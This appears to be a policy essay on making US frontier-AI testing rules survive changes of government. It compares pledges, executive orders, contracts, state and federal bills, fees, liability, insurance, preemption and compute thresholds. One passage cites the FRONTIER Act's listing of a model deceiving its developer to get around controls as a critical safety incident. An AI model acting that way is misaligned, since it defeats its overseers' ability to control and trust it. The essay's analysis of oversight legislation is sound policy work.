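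The pledge has a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers. But a careful lawyer would add "where practicable", leaving little to enforce.

An executive order offers weaker protection than it appears to. Trump's June 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, makes testing depend on funding from Congress and gives nobody a right to sue. If the NSA stopped testing models, neither a developer nor a member of the public could make it resume.

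A contract term affects only developers that want the government's business, though most of the leading ones do. OpenAI included a "procurement gate" in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that this gate relies on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. An agency head can also change standard terms by memo, as Pete Hegseth did when he made "any lawful use" a condition of military AI contracts. Private contracts, such as one in which a bank requires the same test from its AI supplier, are safer from politics because an election won't change their terms.

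States pass AI laws more easily than Congress does, but mostly mild ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. A bill requiring a 30-day test would be among the demanding ones. State laws may also not last. Colorado has already replaced its 2024 AI law with a more business-friendly one, as Bullock notes, even though the same party was in charge throughout.

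Much of a federal testing law's effect depends on what happens when a model fails the test. OpenAI's blueprint would make government testing mandatory, but the testers could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later and based on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse a release. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they also give the federal government a role in testing.

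### Funding and missed deadlines

OpenAI's blueprint would also let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. A hostile administration could then end most testing without repealing anything. Suppose developers release twenty models a year and the testers can finish twelve tests, so eight models go out untested. If a budget cut then halves the number of tests to six, fourteen go out untested.

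If developers had to wait for a test result before releasing a product, a cut to the testers' budget would delay them. They would then have a strong reason to lobby for that budget, but also to lobby for repeal of the requirement. A possible compromise is to charge developers fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, because slow reviews cost them more than the fees do. Fees make an agency less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry it supervises.

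Current proposals differ widely on funding. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have raised CAISI's budget several times over. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would create an under secretary for AI security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections of that act, none of which is about funding.

Legislators also have to decide who does the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to private assessors if a healthy market for them develops. Khan also sees advantages in starting with the government, since there are only about five leading developers and government testers could be faster and more independent. But a president who dislikes testing can shut down a government team much more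 easily than a dozen licensed firms, which would also lobby to protect their income. Using both government and private testers would cost more but be harder to stop.

### Facts, definitions and separate duties

Judging by the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws, a requirement to publish test dates and scores has a better chance in court than a requirement to predict catastrophes. But a company can satisfy a narrow requirement while disclosing little. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

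Outside testing avoids part of this problem. If the testers write the opinion on how dangerous a model is, the developer has to hand over the model but doesn't have to express a view it disagrees with. That should make a free-speech challenge harder, although no court has ruled on such a requirement. Developers would probably object that testing exposes trade secrets, and Trump's order includes rules on confidentiality and on insiders who might leak a model, which are meant to reassure them.

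Vague definitions give a lot of power to whoever runs the agency next. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining it. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act does better by listing four kinds of critical safety incident, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greatly increased risk. A list in a statute is harder to weaken, but it may leave out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

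Each duty should also have its own section and work without the others, and the law should state that the rest survives if a court strikes one part down. Otherwise a court can strike down a lawful duty along with an unconstitutional one, as in the *Fresenius* case. In a testing law, the duty to allow a test should not depend on the duty to publish the scores. Even then, a court could leave in place a law that nobody would have voted for, such as a duty to allow tests whose results stay secret.

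### Neutral names and the choice of agency

A dull name gives opponents less to campaign against, as with the 2020 refrigerant law and ESG in its early years. But renaming fools few people. Lobbyists read bills and would recognise a testing mandate under any title.

A new name is more useful to politicians who already want the practice, as Trump did when he brought back testing as cybersecurity policy. It also helps if the contents change with the name, but that can be a loss, as it was for people who had wanted Idaho's law on pretrial algorithms to address bias. Renaming makes a programme harder for the public to follow.

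The choice of agency also matters. Trump put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to test. The FRONTIER Act would have developers report to the Commerce Department, while a bill summarized by the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have them report to Homeland Security. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. Putting a security agency in charge makes a testing rule easier for Republicans to support, but security agencies publish less than civilian ones, and judges are more reluctant to overrule them.

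### Sponsors from both parties

A party is less likely to repeal a law it helped write. That may help explain why the bipartisan refrigerant law has lasted better than the Democrats' clean-energy credits. An AI law could have similar backing, since Blackburn's December 2025 summary contained much of what the FRONTIER Act proposed seven months later, including requirements that large developers write protocols for catastrophic risks and publish reports on their models.

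Both bills would also prevent states from regulating those risks, a condition Republicans have usually set for their support. The sponsors can negotiate over how much to preempt. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and narrowing its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Some Republicans don't want preemption at all. The Washington Examiner quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, calling it a "non-starter".

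Preempting state laws makes the testing rule more fragile, because opponents then have only one law to attack. Khan also warns that federal test methods may take years to develop, which is another reason to keep state laws in force until those methods are ready.

Critics also suspect that any rule both parties accept will be too weak to matter, and the state laws that CSIS studied give this view some support. Bullock replies that even a neglected law can be useful, because officials can't build expertise in a few months, and the legal powers will already be there if they come to take the danger seriously. This is a good argument for a modest testing law that leaves state rules in place, but it is much less convincing if states have to give up working rules in exchange for federal ones that nobody enforces.

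### Liability, securities law, insurance and security contracts

Supporters can make a new AI safety norm more durable by connecting it to older duties that apply to companies in general. Opponents of AI safety could repeal a testing law, for example, but they are unlikely to repeal the law of negligence.

Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and the habits of careful competitors help courts decide what is reasonable. Once most developers allow outside tests, a developer that skipped them and caused serious harm would have trouble defending itself. Courts sometimes demand more than what is normal in an industry. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though many other tugs had none either.

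Congress could strengthen this link by making a missed test evidence of negligence. On the day Cantwell released her framework, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. OpenAI's blueprint also accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers, but Khan notes that it states only a principle and leaves others to define a workable standard. A more basic limit is that lawsuits come after the harm. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model caused it, and no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

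Securities law covers what companies tell investors. If a developer's share prospectus promised 30 days of outside testing and the testers got only 10, investors who lost money could sue, even if the Securities and Exchange Commission did not act. But judges often dismiss claims based on vague or aspirational statements, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A law requiring companies to disclose specific facts, such as test dates, would make it harder for them to do so.

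Insurers could make testing a condition of cover. American boiler insurers began inspecting their customers' boilers in the 1860s, because explosions cost them money. This incentive can survive political attacks. The insurers that left their climate alliance in 2023 still had to price the risk of fires and storms.

However, insurers usually set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Many insurers would prefer to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Congress could make AI developers buy insurance, as it has made operators of nuclear reactors do since 1957. But it also limited those operators' liability, and AI developers would probably ask for the same.

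Many defence contracts already require suppliers to protect sensitive data and report breaches. Adding a model test to those contracts would be a fairly small change, and security officials appointed by either party would have reasons to keep it. But a developer that depends on a military customer also has to satisfy that customer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how quickly officials can use contracts to pressure a company over its own safety limits.

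### Penalties for quiet withdrawal

A company or agency can undo most versions of the testing rule without announcing it. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this for safety frameworks. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. Fines for breaking the bill's transparency rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could seek them too.

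Disclosing a change thirty days afterward may be too late, because the developer could already have released the model under the weaker policy. A stronger rule would require 90 days' notice before the change and keep the old promise binding during that period. Anthropic openly explained its February 2026 decision on pausing, so the notice period would mainly have given critics three months to respond while the promise was still in force.

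Companies may promise less if promises are hard to withdraw, though a legal minimum would limit how much less.

Outsiders often need employees' help to find out that a company has stopped following its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but Bullock points out that a dangerous model may not break any law. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger.

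Developers can also hide a retreat from their commitments by removing passages from what they publish. Khan suggests they file a complete version with a regulator, who could check what they had removed.

Governments can also abandon a commitment without announcing it. A testing law could require officials to publish how many frontier models developers released each year, how many the government tested and how many testers it employed. Those figures would show whether testing had collapsed, though they would reveal little about any particular model. Publishing them would also draw attention to the programme, which could provoke opponents.

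### What several supports add

To illustrate what having the same rule in several forms can and can't do, suppose the testing rule exists as a company pledge, an executive order and a federal law. Let their chances of surviving a change of government be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which are invented numbers.

If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The chance that at least one survives is therefore 0.92, compared with 0.8 for the federal law alone.

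But the same political event could destroy all three. Imagine a party that campaigns against AI testing, wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and frightens companies into dropping their pledges. If the chance of such a shock is 0.3, and the original figures apply whenever it doesn't happen, then at least one support survives with a chance of 0.7 × 0.92 ≈ 0.64. Adding more supports of the same kind could never raise this above 0.7. A fourth support helps much more if the shock can't reach it:

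| Supports | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| Federal law alone, with no shared shock | 0.80 |
| All three, with no shared shock | 0.92 |
| All three, with a 0.3 chance of a shared shock | 0.64 |
| The same, plus a fourth with a chance of 0.5 that the shock would also destroy | 0.67 |
| The same, plus a fourth with a chance of 0.5 that the shock can't affect | 0.82 |

The campaign against ESG put pressure on climate alliances, fund managers' votes and the federal disclosure rule at roughly the same time, but it had less effect on California's emissions law and on customers who wanted emissions data from their suppliers. The best extra supports for AI testing are likely to be private customers' contracts, negligence law and foreign regulation, though the EU has already narrowed some of its ESG laws, partly under American pressure.

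The calculation is too optimistic in one way, because the only support to survive might be the pledge. It also assumes that each support can work without the others, but a federal testing law needs money, willing officials and a statute. If the chances of keeping those three were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of keeping them all would be 0.08. Fixing a missing part of the main law may therefore do more good than adding another pledge.

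### Keeping a durable rule up to date

Making a rule harder for opponents to change also makes it harder to correct. For example, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after four years developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, and neither definition would cover the new model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips could bring many fairly harmless models above the threshold.

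An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider. DLA Piper points out that in the June draft, the sections on transparency and independent verification would have lapsed after three years along with the preemption of state law, which is odd for a law that its sponsors wanted to be "built to last". An expiry date can also end a rule that hardly anyone opposes, as it did with the chemical-security programme.

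A rule with a scheduled review stays in force if nobody acts. Blackburn's proposal would have the White House science office assess the frontier-model rules every year and recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department change the thresholds itself. Officials would have to review them at least every two years and publish their reasons, and no change could take effect for at least 180 days.

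Officials could only raise the thresholds, so a hostile official could exempt more models, but no official could bring in a smaller model that had turned out to be dangerous. It would be better to let officials raise or lower the thresholds within limits set by Congress, and to consider what a model can do as well as how much computing went into it. Trump's order already uses a test of hacking ability, although the test is classified.

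Giving officials this power has drawbacks. Khan warns that "adaptive" institutions are also discretionary, and that the companies with the most technical knowledge will always try to influence them. Requiring public comment and a reasoned explanation makes such influence harder, but the process can take a year or more, and developers release new models every few months. Bullock adds that courts have become sceptical of agencies that interpret their powers broadly, so a law should state plainly what officials may change.

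Congress could sensibly set the duty to test, the minimum length of a test and the main dangers to test for, and let officials update the particular tests. The refrigerant law divides the work roughly this way.

States can also keep the rules current, if federal law lets them go further. Bullock mainly feared that the June draft would lock in a framework that was adequate for 2026 but not for later models, because states pass new AI laws far more readily than Congress does. But letting states go further would mean that developers face different rules in different states, which preemption is meant to prevent.

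### Whether voters should be able to end a safety rule

Voters who elect a government that promised to end AI testing could fairly ask why anyone had designed the testing rule to resist them. Most of the measures above only slow a reversal or make it public, but some can prevent one. Under the filibuster, 41 senators can block the repeal of a law even when a majority of voters and legislators want it repealed.

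The objection is stronger against norms that no legislature approved. Vivek Ramaswamy complained that clients had never agreed to ESG, and the same complaint could apply to a few AI companies setting safety policy for everyone. A statute that both parties voted for has a much better claim to last than a private pact. Khan similarly argues, in response to OpenAI's blueprint, that a government is not really making democratic decisions if it merely approves companies' proposals. It needs enough expertise to write different proposals itself.

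Leaving AI safety to each administration doesn't give voters much control either. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed his testing order, his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Congress had not designed those controls for AI models, and Anthropic got no due process.

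Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order. A durable law can therefore limit officials who want to do too much as well as those who want to do nothing.

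Supporters of safety rules also argue that voters can cancel an unnecessary test but can't reverse a catastrophe. That is a good reason to make some rules hard to remove, but nearly every political movement believes its opponents will do permanent damage. Testing and reporting deserve more protection than, say, a permanent ban on a type of model, because they give voters information and leave the decision to them. A testing programme that keeps its results secret deserves much less protection.
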